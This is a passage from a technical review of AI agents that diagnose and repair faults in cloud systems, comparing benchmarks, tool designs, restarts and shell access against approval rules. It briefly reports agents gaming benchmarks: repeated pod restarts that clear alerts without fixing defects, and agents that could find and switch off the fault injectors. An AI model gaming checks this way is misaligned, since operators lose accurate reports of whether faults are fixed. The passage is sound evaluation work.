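The weaker models also misused the diagnosis tools, in different ways. Qwen3-8B called them in only 0.8% of runs, so their advice can't explain why its accuracy dropped when they became available. It took more steps and made more malformed calls, apparently because it handled the longer list of tools poorly. Qwen3-32B got suspects as accurate as Qwen3.7-Plus did, but overrode nearly a third of the correct ones. Qwen3-235B-A22B often ran the tool that combines evidence on a shorter period, and when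 it did, the accuracy of the tool's top suspect fell from 83% to 53%.

The researchers did not test the weaker models with diagnosis tools alone, which would have been the natural choice for a cheap model that struggles with a long list. It is also unclear whether models stronger than Qwen3.7-Plus would do even better with code only.

### Naming the kind of fault

Finding the faulty service was much easier than identifying the kind of fault. Qwen3.7-Plus identified the kind correctly at most 49.0% of the time with any combination of tools, compared with 20% for guessing among five equally common kinds. With code only, it named the right service but the wrong kind of fault in 46.2% of all runs.

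Luo and colleagues found that the agent tends to name a fault after its most prominent symptom. Many faults cause high processor use and slow responses, so the agent reported most memory and disk faults as processor faults. With code only, it recognized 28.9% of the memory faults and none of the disk faults. With all three kinds of ready-made tools, it recognized 77.8% of the memory faults and 29.8% of the disk faults, but its score on network delays fell from 84.4% to 50.2%. It almost never recognized lost packets with any of these tools.

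Adding evidence analysis improved the naming of the fault on all three applications, including those where it led the agent to the wrong service. The agent may well recognize a disk fault from an abnormal disk reading, even if it then attributes the fault to the wrong service.

### Separating evidence extraction from reasoning

Luo and colleagues tested only metrics, not logs or traces. Researchers had injected all the faults, and all four models come from one family. The agents diagnosed recorded failures but repaired nothing, so the results can't show which tools lead to better repairs. Each case had only 49 to 238 metrics, few enough for a short program to check them all.

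The code-only approach has done far worse on OpenRCA, whose cases contain far more telemetry. *EviRCA* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) ran OpenRCA's own agent on 335 cases from a bank, a telecoms company and an online marketplace. The agent's planner instructs an executor, which writes and runs Python on the raw telemetry. The agent solved 13.4% of the cases with Qwen3.7-Plus, the same model that had localized 85.4% of faults with code only.

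The two scores are not comparable because OpenRCA gives credit only if every requested detail is right, and those details may include the kind of fault. By that standard, the earlier agent would also have failed the 46.2% of runs in which it misnamed the fault. But the amount and variety of data probably affect the scores too. Gopal and Krishnan observed that OpenRCA's agent often skipped some of the available files and tended to settle on the first anomaly it detected.

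EviRCA, the system that Wang and colleagues built, takes the search away from the model. Ordinary code goes through the telemetry and produces a small set of evidence cards. Each card describes one abnormal kind of reading on one component, with its start time, the metrics that support it and the kinds of fault it might indicate. The code works in four steps:

1. It calculates what is normal for each metric over the whole day, then picks a test to suit the metric's shape. A metric that usually sits near zero, for example, has to rise by a minimum absolute amount, because even a trivial change would be a large multiple of its usual value.
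2. It checks the traces for failed or slow calls and the logs for telltale bursts of messages, and makes cards for these too.
3. It groups related cards. If several pods on one machine slow down together, it adds a card for the machine.
4. If it has found nothing, it passes on the strongest of the weaker signals, so that the model always has something to start from.

The model then reads the cards and investigates them with a few reading tools. It can request a shortened version of a metric, a ranking of the slowest services or a sample of log lines, but it can't run code.

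In one of the telecoms cases, the model had to name the cause of a failure that occurred between 04:00 and 04:30. The code produced six cards: two databases with bursts of connections shortly after 04:00, two slow pods, and two machines with high processor use. The company's overall health metric did not worsen until 04:19, so the model ruled out the databases. One of the pods was unusually slow and had been using a lot of processor time since 04:19. A fault in its machine should also have affected another pod running there, but that pod was healthy, so the model correctly concluded that the slow pod itself had a processor fault.

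EviRCA solved 40.6% of the cases with Qwen3.7-Plus and 43.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. No baseline solved more than 15.2%, including one that received samples of metrics engineers had selected as useful for diagnosis. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, EviRCA also used 15 to 26 times fewer tokens than OpenRCA's agent. On the bank's cases, it used about 102,000 tokens per case, compared with 1.53 million for OpenRCA's agent.

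Some of EviRCA's improvement may come from knowledge that engineers supply, so the result doesn't prove that taking code away from the model causes it. Engineers have to write a description of each system, covering the layout of its data, which pods run on which machine, and which faults each kind of reading can indicate. On the telecoms cases, the share solved fell by 37.3 percentage points when the researchers removed the step that groups related cards. A code-writing agent that received the same description, or a ready-made function for grouping the cards, might have done much better than OpenRCA's agent.

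The remaining errors were mostly errors of judgement. Among the single-fault cases that EviRCA got wrong, the true component was missing from the cards in only 22.5%. In 35%, the model chose a component with a stronger anomaly further along the chain of effects, and in 21% it chose the wrong kind of fault. Luo and colleagues also found that when Qwen3.7-Plus blamed the wrong service, it had usually considered the right one during the run. In Gopal and Krishnan's audit, too, the agent had overlooked or misread evidence far more often than it had lacked it.

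Fixed extraction fails badly on some kinds of fault. On the marketplace, the cards omitted the true component in 89.6% of the network faults that EviRCA got wrong. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the model can't recover a signal the extraction code missed. An agent that can run code could in principle search the raw data again, although the agent they tested rarely did so successfully.

### Keeping large outputs out of the model's context

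A model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, is limited. Every tool result stays in the conversation, so a single large one can fill the window and end an investigation.

*Context Engineering Lessons from Building Azure SRE Agent* (sanchitmehta, 2025), a post on a Microsoft blog, describes a failure of Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's product for investigating incidents in its cloud. A user requested every column of an internal log table with about 3,000 columns. Fewer than ten log entries came to more than 200,000 tokens, which filled the context window, and the user got an error message instead of an answer.

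Microsoft's engineers changed how such results reach the model:

1. The program around the model intercepts any tool result that could be large and writes it to a file in a sandbox.
2. The model receives a reference to the file instead of its contents.
3. The model asks which columns exist, keeps those that concern errors, and writes code to search them, for example for requests slower than 99% of the rest.
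4. Only the output of that code enters the conversation.

The model chooses what to filter out, as a programmer would, and it can return to the file if its first choice was wrong. A filter that runs before the investigation starts doesn't allow this.

The team treats metrics the same way. It used to put them into the conversation and ask the model to spot anything unusual, which worked for short periods and simple questions. Now the model writes a short program to do the arithmetic. According to sanchitmehta, metric analysis had been the largest source of tool failures, and after the change there were none, even though the agent could now examine periods about ten times as long. The post gives no counts or controlled comparison. The team also replaced most of its narrow tools with wide ones, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed to the agent's reliability.

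This design lets the agent run any analysis program without giving it broad shell access to the live system. The program runs on a copy of the data, so a faulty one wastes time and may produce a wrong answer, but it can't delete anything that customers use. The query that fetches the data still puts some load on the live system.

### Finding the right data on a working monitoring system

In the tests on recorded failures, somebody had already gathered the telemetry for the right half-hour. An agent at a company has to find that telemetry first, usually by writing queries in the monitoring system's specialized languages.

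Grafana Labs' *Introducing o11y-bench* (2026) presents a benchmark that tests this skill ("o11y" is short for "observability"). Grafana is a widely used program for querying telemetry and displaying it on dashboards. In the benchmark, agents use the Model Context Protocol to access a real copy of Grafana filled with synthetic metrics, logs and traces. The 63 tasks include querying each kind of telemetry, investigating incidents and repairing dashboards. In one task, the agent must find which service built up the largest backlog of retries over the past six hours, how large it became, and whether the next-worst service had a comparable problem.

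A fluent answer can easily contain a wrong number, so the grading program checks the facts. If an agent reports that the slowest 5% of requests took at least 2.3 seconds, the program runs its own query on the same data and compares the results. If an agent claims to have repaired a dashboard, the program opens the saved dashboard and runs its query.

Grafana Labs tested 29 model variants three times on each task and calculated two scores. One is the average over the three attempts, and the other counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. Many models could solve a task once, but far fewer could do it every time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had the best average with extended reasoning off. With reasoning set to high, it had the second-best average but solved more tasks at least once.

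More investigation did not always help. On the question about retries, agents that reasoned at length or used many tokens gathered too much information and ran out of time, while more focused agents went straight to the relevant queries. This was only one task, but it fits the wider pattern that unneeded evidence distracts agents.

Tools can also take over the search for data. Snowflake, which sells a monitoring product called Observe, gave Claude Code 56 questions about a monitored system and ran each three times with Claude Opus 4.7. With only raw queries and keyword search, the agent passed 7.8% of the runs. Snowflake then added tools that translate a word such as "payments" into the name of a service and list the data available for it, and the pass rate rose to 26.2%. It reached 69.0% with tools that report whether a service is healthy and what it depends on. The average number of tool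 calls per investigation fell from 15 to 6.

The direction of this result is believable, but its size may be specific to the test. Snowflake wrote the questions, studied the agent's failures to decide which tools to build, and sells the tools. A single new tool can answer some of the questions almost directly, such as which datasets cover the payment service. The test therefore measures how well the tools handle questions their designers anticipated, and gives little idea of how an agent would handle an unfamiliar failure.

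Other vendors are building similar aids. Help Net Security's *Grafana Labs connects observability and incident response with Knowledge Graph* (2026) describes a map of services, databases and machines that agents can query instead of working out the connections from raw telemetry each time. Errors in the map can mislead an agent that relies on it. For example, if the map omits a dependency, the agent may never look at the service where the fault began.

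### Analysis for engineers on call

The same choice about how much to analyse in advance arises when the reader is a person. *AI in SRE* (site reliability engineering), by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes several tools Google has built to investigate an incident and give the results to the engineer on call. The simplest intercepts an alert and spends about two minutes collecting related anomalies, recent changes and similar past incidents. It can only read data, and a separate system carries out repairs. It links each finding to its source data so the engineer can check the evidence before acting on it.

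Google's incident hypotheses provide more analysis. A language model combines the telemetry with past incidents and written procedures, suggests a single likely cause and proposes ways to verify it. In an A/B test, where some incidents received this aid and others did not, the hypotheses cut the average time to mitigate an incident by 10%. Investigation dashboards do even more of the analysis. They run over a hundred specialized checks, written by the teams that know each product, and assemble the graphs relevant to the incident. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that these dashboards cut the average time to mitigate by roughly 44% for the incidents they support.

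Google reports both figures about its own tools without giving the number of incidents or the margin of error. The 10% is more credible because it comes from an A/B test. The paper does not explain how Google measured the 44%, which covers only supported incidents. These may well be familiar failures for which a team had already written a check, and engineers might have resolved them faster than average even without the dashboard.

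## Whether a correct diagnosis is needed for a successful repair

Most of the tests described so far scored an agent on whether it named the cause of a failure, but the company running the service mainly wants it to work again. Suppose that a new version of the ticket agency's payment service leaks memory and crashes every few hours. An agent that reports the leak has diagnosed the fault. An agent that restarts the service stops the crashes only until the memory fills up again. An agent that restores the previous version removes the fault, and it can choose this repair without knowing about the leak, because the crashes began after the release.

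Researchers need a different test for each of these results. They score a diagnosis by comparing it with the cause they planted. They check whether the symptom has gone by seeing if the alerts have stopped or customers' requests succeed. They have to look for the defect itself to tell whether the fault has gone, because a service with a leak can seem healthy for hours after a restart.

### Earlier tests on running systems

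In *AIOpsLab*, Chen, Shetty and colleagues built an environment that runs demonstration applications, plants faults in them and lets agents respond, with separate tasks for detection, localization, root cause analysis and mitigation. The researchers hold that a good mitigation should restore service by correcting the one wrong setting instead of reconfiguring everything, and should not cause new faults elsewhere.

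Clark and colleagues, who built the SREGym suite, object to scoring diagnosis and repair separately. In a real incident, what an agent learns during diagnosis affects its repair, and a failed repair sends it back to diagnosis.

*ITBench*, which Jha, Arora and colleagues published in 2025, also stages failures on live systems. It is an example of how a weak check can count a problem as repaired when only the symptom is gone. Clark and colleagues report that a program that simply keeps restarting pods can "solve" 8 of ITBench's 18 mitigation problems, because the restarts clear the alert without fixing the defect.

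Agents can also exploit the way researchers cause the failures. In both AIOpsLab and ITBench, the programs that inject faults run as identifiable pods, so an agent can find them and switch them off. Some ITBench scenarios use Chaos Mesh, a tool that deliberately disturbs a system, such as by killing pods or dropping packets. These scenarios have no defect to repair, and the only fix is to stop the tool. *Auditable Graph-Guided Root Cause Analysis for Kubernetes Incidents* (2026) describes a system that solved all five such cases in a set of recorded ITBench failures. But the correct answer was the Chaos Mesh object, which was listed in the data the agent read. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't show that the system could infer a hidden cause from its symptoms.

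### Why a recording can't test a repair

In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) replaced the live system with recordings. They caused each failure on a real Kubernetes cluster, confirmed that it had the intended effect, and saved the cluster's state, logs, metrics and events. The collection has 754 cases covering 57 types of fault. An agent chooses what to inspect, much as it would on a live cluster, and the test program returns the saved response.

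In one case, the agent is told only that payments are failing on Train Ticket. It has to ask what the payment service depends on, choose the order service from the list and request that service's logs. The logs show that writes to a database are failing because it is in read-only mode.

Recordings make comparisons between agents fairer. The same planted fault can be mild in one live run and severe in another, depending on traffic and on where Kubernetes places the pods, so one agent may get an easier incident. Live tests are also slow, because researchers have to restore a clean system before every run.

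However, a recording contains only the responses that somebody saved. If an agent restores a missing environment variable, the recording can't show whether the shop recovers, because nobody made that change when the researchers captured the data. Wang, Yu and colleagues therefore leave repair out of their test. Clark and colleagues argue that a snapshot reduces troubleshooting to sorting through logs. That seems too harsh for Cloud-OpsBench, where the agent decides what to read next, although the agent still can't send a test request to tell two causes apart.

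Recordings also let researchers check how an agent reached its answer. For each case, Wang, Yu and colleagues listed the facts needed to justify the diagnosis. The best of eleven models named both the right component and the right type of fault in 78% of cases on Online Boutique and 68% on Train Ticket. OpenAI's GPT-5 gave a correct diagnosis without gathering all the supporting evidence in 33.1% of cases on Online Boutique and 29.4% on Train Ticket. So even a correct diagnosis may be partly a guess, which an engineer approving a repair would want to know.

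### How SREGym stages and scores a failure

SREGym has 90 problems on live Kubernetes clusters. It simulates wrong settings, application bugs, disk errors, operating system faults, incorrect actions by the programs that manage a cluster, and several faults at once. The suite hides its fault injectors from the agents.

Production systems always have minor troubles unrelated to the incident, so the researchers ran every problem both with and without noise, which they define as brief disturbances that clear up by themselves. In the noisy runs, the suite picked two kinds of disturbance at random every five minutes, such as an unrelated pod restarting or a few lost network packets, and ran each for two minutes.

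In each run, the agent first submits a description of the root cause in ordinary language. It then tries to repair the system and makes a second submission to report that it has finished. Nobody tells it whether its diagnosis was right.

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scores the diagnosis by comparing it with a description of the planted fault and answering nine yes-or-no questions. Three are about location, for example whether the agent named the component where the fault began. Three are about the nature of the fault, including details such as the name of a missing variable. The last three are about scope, for example whether the agent blamed components that had nothing to do with the failure. All nine count equally:

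```
          number of "yes" answers
score  =  -----------------------      correct if score >= 7/9
                     9
```

A diagnosis that is entirely wrong about location, nature or scope gets at most 6/9 and fails. But a failing diagnosis may still contain what the agent needs for the repair. In the shop without CART_ADDR, an agent might name the missing variable but also blame two healthy services and leave out an affected one. It could lose three points and fail, but still repair the shop by restoring the variable.

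The model's verdict matched a human expert's on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses. Two of the tested agents use the same model, which could in principle bias it towards their answers. The verdicts of two other judge models matched its own in 88% and 91% of cases.

Ordinary code scores the repair, with a separate check for each problem. Each check tests whether the planted fault is gone and whether the system is healthy, using measures such as the share of user requests that succeed. Clark and colleagues call this score "mitigation", but passing requires removing the fault as well as restoring service, so a restart that only hides a symptom should fail.

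### What the agents achieved

The researchers ran each agent three times on every problem, with a limit of 30 minutes per run. Each cell gives the result without noise, then with noise:

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both in the same run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% / 51.5% | 78.5% / 61.1% | 54.8% / 39.6% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% / 38.1% | 40.4% / 41.9% | 27.4% / 26.7% |
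| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% / 62.6% | 75.6% / 76.3% | 60.7% / 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% / 59.3% | 63.7% / 61.9% | 53.3% / 45.9% |

In May 2026, Clark and colleagues reported a repair rate of 60.6% without noise for Stratus on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 model, but their breakdown by problem type implied about 40%. The November version of the paper gives 40.4%, and its tables are consistent with each other.

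Noise made every agent worse at diagnosis. Clark and colleagues conclude that noise harms repair less than diagnosis, which is true of three of the four rows. In the fourth, Stratus on Sonnet 4.6, the repair rate fell by 17 points and the diagnosis rate by 10. That agent often ran out of time in the noisy runs.

The researchers also read the agents' runs and found that all the agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the fault. In one problem, a service crashes because it can't log in to its database, where someone has set a wrong password. Agents often blamed a memory shortage because the containers had low memory limits. Yet they had seen that a basic network connection to the database worked while the service's own connection failed, which suggests a login problem. In one run, the agent several times mentioned the command that sets the password as a possible cause, but still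 settled on memory.

### Hardware faults and failures that sustain themselves

The agents did much worse on 13 problems of kinds that AIOpsLab and ITBench don't include. These are the results without noise, with the 34 problems taken from the two older suites for comparison:

| Agent and model | Both right, older problems | Both right, new kinds | Diagnosis, new kinds | Repair, new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
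| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% | 17.9% | 33.3% | 59.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.8% | 28.2% | 38.5% | 74.4% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 41.0% |

The last three columns cover 13 problems, so each percentage comes from only 39 runs. Claude Code's rate for getting both right on these problems rose to 48.7% with noise, which is hard to explain except by chance. The drop from the older problems is large enough to take seriously, but the ranking of the agents may well be unreliable.

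One of the new problems simulates a failing disk. The disk occasionally returns errors when a program reads a file, and the databases on that machine crash with an "input/output error". In nine runs without noise, three each by Stratus, Claude Code and Codex, no diagnosis scored above 0.22, or two "yes" answers out of nine. The agents blamed dropped connections, heavy traffic or an application that failed to handle the error. According to Clark and colleagues, the agents never suggested checking the disk, a standard step for an engineer who sees such errors.

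Other problems involve metastable failures, in which a system stays overloaded after the event that overloaded it has passed. To create one, the researchers set a hotel booking application to give up on a call after 50 milliseconds and retry it up to 30 times. They then sent it 3,000 requests a second and briefly strained its processors, which started a retry storm.

Each of these problems combines a bad setting in the application with a limit on the resources it can use. The agents usually found the bad setting, which is visible in traces and configuration. They almost never found the resource limit, which produces no errors, and no agent worked out how the two interacted. In some runs, the agent still recovered the system by correcting the setting and restarting the services, which cleared the backlog of retries. If the resource limit stayed in place, the application would still have little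 spare capacity for the next disturbance.

A wrong diagnosis can also prevent this kind of lucky recovery. In another problem, a setting makes programs spend too much time on garbage collection, which reclaims memory they no longer need. One agent saw in the traces that calls to the profile service took about 300 milliseconds longer than the service's own work. It wrongly concluded that somebody had added a network rule delaying traffic by 150 milliseconds in each direction. The agent tried to deal with this nonexistent rule and never did the restart needed to break the loop.

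### Repairs after a wrong diagnosis

Because every run has both scores, Clark and colleagues could calculate how often a repair succeeded after a correct diagnosis and after a wrong one. Again, each cell gives the result without noise, then with noise:

| Agent and model | Repaired after a correct diagnosis | Repaired after a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.2% / 77.0% | 61.5% / 44.3% |
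| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 67.9% / 69.9% | 21.7% / 24.6% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.6% / 85.8% | 54.1% / 60.4% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 76.2% / 77.5% | 34.6% / 39.1% |

A correct diagnosis is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient. Without noise, the agents failed to repair 11 to 32% of the faults they had diagnosed correctly, and repaired 22 to 62% of those they had not. For Stratus on Sonnet 4.6, the overall repair rate breaks down as follows:

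```
diagnosis correct, then repaired    0.615 x 0.892  =  0.549
diagnosis wrong, then repaired      0.385 x 0.615  =  0.237

-----
all successful repairs                                0.785
```

About 30% of this agent's successful repairs followed a wrong diagnosis. The share was 32% for Stratus on Kimi K2.5, 20% for Claude Code and 16% for Codex. It was much higher on the new kinds of failure, where 18 of Claude Code's 29 successful repairs in runs without noise followed a wrong diagnosis.

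The gap between the two columns probably overstates how much a correct diagnosis helps. A missing environment variable is easy to find and restore, while a failing disk is hard to find and fix. Repairs would therefore succeed more often after correct diagnoses even if the agent didn't use the diagnosis.

Clark and colleagues saw agents succeed after a wrong diagnosis, sometimes because the agent recognized a symptom and applied a remedy that usually works for it. For example, an agent that wrongly blames memory might reinstall the service from its original configuration file, which would also restore a missing variable.

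In other runs, the agent noticed that the failure persisted after its first attempt, formed a new hypothesis and tried again. Without noise, Stratus on Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.82 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a correct one. It also ran 66 reading commands during the repair when the diagnosis was wrong, compared with 17 when it was right. With noise, it made only 1.61 attempts after a wrong diagnosis, and its success rate in those runs fell from 61.5% to 44.3%. Stratus on Kimi K2.5 hardly increased its attempts after a wrong diagnosis even without noise, and it repaired only 21.7% of those faults.

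An agent that submits a wrong diagnosis may keep investigating and understand the fault by the time it repairs it. SREGym scores only the diagnosis submitted before the repair, so it counts such a run as a repair after a wrong diagnosis. The paper does not report how many of these repairs came after the agent had understood the fault. The share made without any understanding is therefore unknown, but it must be lower than these figures suggest.

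### Restarting a service before anyone knows the cause

Restarts are where this matters most in practice, because they are quick and often work, but can destroy evidence. `kubectl rollout`, the subcommand that restarts services, made up 29 to 40% of the kubectl commands that Claude Code and Codex used to change the system. (Engineers can also use it just to check on a restart in progress, so the share of actual restarts may be lower.)

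The argument for restarting before diagnosing the fault is that it reduces the effect on customers. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) instructs an agent to put fast mitigation first for this reason, and lets it continue investigating afterwards. Operational actions such as restarts also resolve most incidents, according to research that Cui and colleagues cite.

A restart clears a program's memory and closes its open connections, but it doesn't erase telemetry already stored elsewhere. If the stored logs and metrics are enough to find the cause, the company loses little by restarting before diagnosing the fault.

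Suppose instead that the evidence exists only in the memory of the ticket agency's leaking payment service. Restarting takes 2 minutes, and investigating first would add 30 minutes of downtime (both figures are invented). Fifteen restarts would therefore cause as much downtime as the investigation. If the service crashes once a day, engineers have two weeks to arrange to save a copy of its memory at the next crash.

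This calculation assumes that the fault does no harm between crashes and that it will recur. A fault that charges some customers twice does more damage every hour, even if every restart appears to succeed. A database on a failing disk may restart and then lose more data. If a failure happens only once a year, engineers who lose the evidence may wait a year for another chance to find the cause.

Engineers can often restore service and still keep most of the evidence needed for a diagnosis. In Kubernetes, they can change the label on a faulty pod so that it stops receiving requests and a new pod takes its place. The old pod keeps running, so an agent can examine it after service is restored. This works only if the replacement is healthy, so it would help with a slow resource leak but not with a setting missing from every copy.

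Without a diagnosis, it is also harder to tell whether a repair will last. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* instructs its agent to treat an incident as mitigated only when the cluster is "genuinely healthy", not when the obvious crashes have stopped. The agent has to check that the pods are ready, that the services can reach each other and that typical user requests succeed. A service with a memory leak would pass all these checks just after a restart. An agent that knew about the leak would know to watch the service's memory.

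Repeated attempts are also risky because each one changes a system that customers are using. SREGym checks the system after the agent has finished, so a repair that caused a brief outage can score as well as a clean one. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that agents should get more authority only when tests at that level of authority show both recovery and acceptable side effects. SREGym provides good evidence about recovery but much less about side effects. Clark and colleagues themselves warn that a high score is not enough to show that an agent is safe to use in production.

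It seems reasonable to let an agent restart a service it doesn't understand, provided that it saves the evidence first and the incident stays open until somebody finds the cause. A series of speculative configuration changes is much harder to justify, because the changes may interact and leave a system that no longer matches the engineers' description of it.

### A specialist agent and a coding agent on the same model

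Stratus and Claude Code both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the results also give some idea of how much the program around a model matters. Stratus, the specialist agent, filters telemetry before the model reads it and can undo a failed repair before trying again. Claude Code works through a shell and lacks Stratus's purpose-built telemetry tools.

| | Stratus | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Both right, without noise | 54.8% | 60.7% |
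| Both right, with noise | 39.6% | 53.7% |
| Tokens per run, without noise | 812,000 | 1.47 million |
| Tokens per run, with noise | 464,000 | 1.71 million |
| Average time to diagnosis, without noise | 114 seconds | 293 seconds |
| Average time to repair, without noise | 771 seconds | 702 seconds |

Without noise, Claude Code's lead of 5.9 points could be due to chance. The paper gives no margins of error, but if the 270 runs per agent are treated as independent, the lead is only about 1.4 standard errors. The lead of 14 points with noise is much more convincing, at about 3.3 standard errors. Without noise, Stratus was slightly ahead on repairs alone, which the researchers attribute to its ability to undo a change and retry.

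Claude Code succeeded more often than Stratus but used more tokens per success. Without noise, it used about 2.4 million tokens for every run in which it got both the diagnosis and the repair right, compared with about 1.5 million for Stratus. The added cost would hardly matter to a company that loses thousands of dollars a minute during an outage, but it might matter to one that sends every minor alert to an agent.

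The comparison can't show whether the shell itself helped, because the two agents also differ in their instructions, how they divide up the work and how much telemetry reaches the model. Both could run any kubectl command, and more than 60% of each agent's tool calls were read-only kubectl commands. Only 2 to 3% of Claude Code's calls queried metrics, logs or traces directly, compared with about 15 to 17% of Stratus's. Claude Code still diagnosed more of the faults correctly, perhaps because many of SREGym's faults are wrong settings that an agent can find by reading the cluster's configuration.

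## Broad shell access compared with a fixed set of actions

The SREGym tests gave every agent unrestricted use of kubectl, so they don't measure how many faults the agents would have repaired with a narrower interface, or how much damage such an interface might have prevented. A company that puts an agent on its own live system has to weigh the faults the agent couldn't repair with limited access against the risk that, with broader access, it would destroy something valuable while repairing a minor fault.

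### One repair through four interfaces

In the online shop without CART_ADDR, the agent had to restore one environment variable. Here is that repair through four interfaces, from the broadest to the narrowest (the address and the last two tools are invented):

```
open shell        OLD=$(git show HEAD~1:frontend.env | grep CART_ADDR)
                  kubectl set env deployment/frontend "$OLD"

wide tool         kubectl("set env deployment/frontend CART_ADDR=cart:8080")

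typed tool        set_variable(service="frontend", name="CART_ADDR",
                               value="cart:8080")

restricted set    restore_variable(service="frontend", name="CART_ADDR")
```

With an open shell, the agent can write a short program that finds the old address in the shop's version history and applies it. The same shell would also let the agent delete that history. With the wide tool, the agent can't run `git`, so it has to find the address through kubectl or another reading tool.

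A typed tool performs one kind of operation and accepts only parameters of declared types. `set_variable` can change any variable of any service, possibly to a wrong value, but it can't delete a service. `restore_variable`, which belongs to the fixed set of actions, looks up the last working value itself, so the agent can't supply a wrong address. If the set hadn't included this action, the agent could only have reported that the variable was missing.

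Typed tools restrict an agent only if it doesn't also have shell access. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compared agents that had Model Context Protocol (MCP) tools with agents that used the command line. The agents with MCP tools used them exclusively in only 6 of 21 runs.

How an agent writes a call doesn't determine how much the call can do. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) notes that command-line programs grant their full capability by default, while protocol servers expose only declared operations. But a server can declare one operation that accepts any kubectl command, as SREGym's does.

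The format of an agent's actions can affect its performance even when the available operations stay the same. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (Shi, Pang and Li, 2026) compared identical operations offered as protocol tools and as text commands. In a simulated household, Qwen3-14B scored 56.7 with commands and 20.1 with tools. In a simulated web shop, it scored 59.5 with commands and 64.4 with tools. So when an agent does better with a shell than with typed tools, part of the difference may come from the format rather than the shell's wider powers.

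### The case for breadth

Supporters of broad access point out that incidents are often unforeseen, since engineers usually fix the faults they can predict. However, an unforeseen cause may still have a familiar repair, such as returning to the previous version after a bad release. Cui and colleagues cite research that found that operational actions of this kind resolve most incidents, so a short list of them could cover a large share of the incidents that nobody predicted.

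The list will still have gaps, because it contains only the actions its designers thought of. sanchitmehta gives an example from Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent. A deployment of the team's own AI infrastructure started to fail. The agent found a quota error in the logs, checked the subscription's limits, chose the right category of support request and filed a ticket. The next morning, the team had an email confirming the higher quota. Nobody had built a tool for support requests, but the agent could file the ticket through `az`, the command-line program for Microsoft's cloud.

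An agent with a fixed list of actions could have handed the same diagnosis to an engineer, who would have filed the ticket in a few minutes. The gap in the list would have caused some delay but destroyed nothing. That delay is minor for a quota request but serious if payments are failing at 3 a.m. and the engineer is asleep.

Models also already know common command lines, because their training data contains many examples of `kubectl` and `az`, whereas they first encounter a company's own tool in its description. sanchitmehta argues that custom tools work against this knowledge. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* offers some support from a software task on a service with a mature command-line program. In runs with protocol tools, 12.9% of spending went to work the agents never completed, compared with 2.2% in command-line runs.

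Familiarity does not always help, though, as Qwen3-14B's opposite results in the household and the web shop show. It also adds risk on a live system, because a model that learned `kubectl set env` in training also learned `kubectl delete` equally well.

Tool descriptions take up space in the model's context window. If each description took 200 tokens (an invented figure), a hundred tools would use 20,000 tokens before the agent read any logs. This is a good argument against a long catalogue, but a restricted set of ten actions would use only 2,000 tokens.

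### How Azure SRE Agent moved from narrow tools to a shell

The Azure SRE Agent team has published the most detailed account of trying narrow tools on production incidents and giving them up. The engineers started with a separate tool for each action and guardrails for each tool, because they did not trust the model in production. Within two weeks they had more than 100 tools. They added a tool for each unusual request, a guardrail for each misuse, and an exception for each guardrail that was too strict. The agent handled the situations they had planned for and did badly on others.

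They then gave the model two wide tools, `az` and `kubectl`. They also divided the work among more than 50 specialist agents, each responsible for one Azure service and able to hand an investigation to another agent. Problems that needed more than four handoffs almost always failed. Each agent had information only about the specialists it could call directly, so it could tell a user that nobody could help when the right specialist was three handoffs away. Some agents passed a problem back and forth without progress, and others kept investigating their own service when the cause was in a different one.

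The team replaced the specialists with a few generalists and ended up with five core tools. sanchitmehta reports that the agent became more reliable. The trouble with handoffs is evidence against dividing an investigation among narrow agents. It has little bearing on whether to restrict repairs, since a single generalist could investigate freely and still have only ten permitted actions.

The team redesigned the agent again a few months later. *The Agent that investigates itself* (sanchitmehta, 2026) explains that the agent did well mainly on incidents for which engineers had already prepared response plans and log queries, and had nowhere to start on anything new. The team therefore gave it a workspace of ordinary files containing source code, written procedures, descriptions of the log tables and notes from past investigations. The agent also has a full shell inside a sandbox, where it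 can run any program and install new ones.

The on-call engineers judged whether each investigation had addressed the actual root cause. On novel incidents, the share of investigations that met this standard rose from 45% to 75%.

The new workspace allowed the agent to diagnose a problem in its own service. The service saves money by reusing text that a model has already processed, which works only if each new prompt begins with the same text. For one model, the reused share fell from about 70% to 48% within a week. The agent compared the fall with the deployment history, traced it to a code change that had rearranged the prompts so that they no longer began alike, and submitted a correction. It needed access to the code because the metrics showed the fall but not its cause.

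The rise from 45% to 75% doesn't show that the shell caused the improvement. The team measured its own product, and the post gives neither the number of incidents nor a comparison group. The agent gained the shell, the source code and a new kind of memory in the same redesign. Source code alone helped every model that Gong and colleagues tested, so it may account for much of the gain. The program around a model can also make a large difference. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, the cost of a task differed by a factor of 5 to 28 between agent programs even when none had protocol tools attached.

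The score also covers only the investigation. An agent could identify the cause correctly and then damage the system while repairing it, and the incident would still count as a success.

### Which changes still need approval

The full shell runs in the sandbox, and commands that change customers' Azure resources face further rules. Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations* and Microsoft's *Run modes* describe two modes:

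| Command | Review mode | Autonomous mode |
|---|---|---|
| `az` commands that read | run at once | run at once |
| `az` commands that change something, such as a restart | wait for an administrator's approval | run at once |
| `az` commands that delete or remove | never run | never run |
| `az keyvault` commands, which handle stored secrets | never run | never run |

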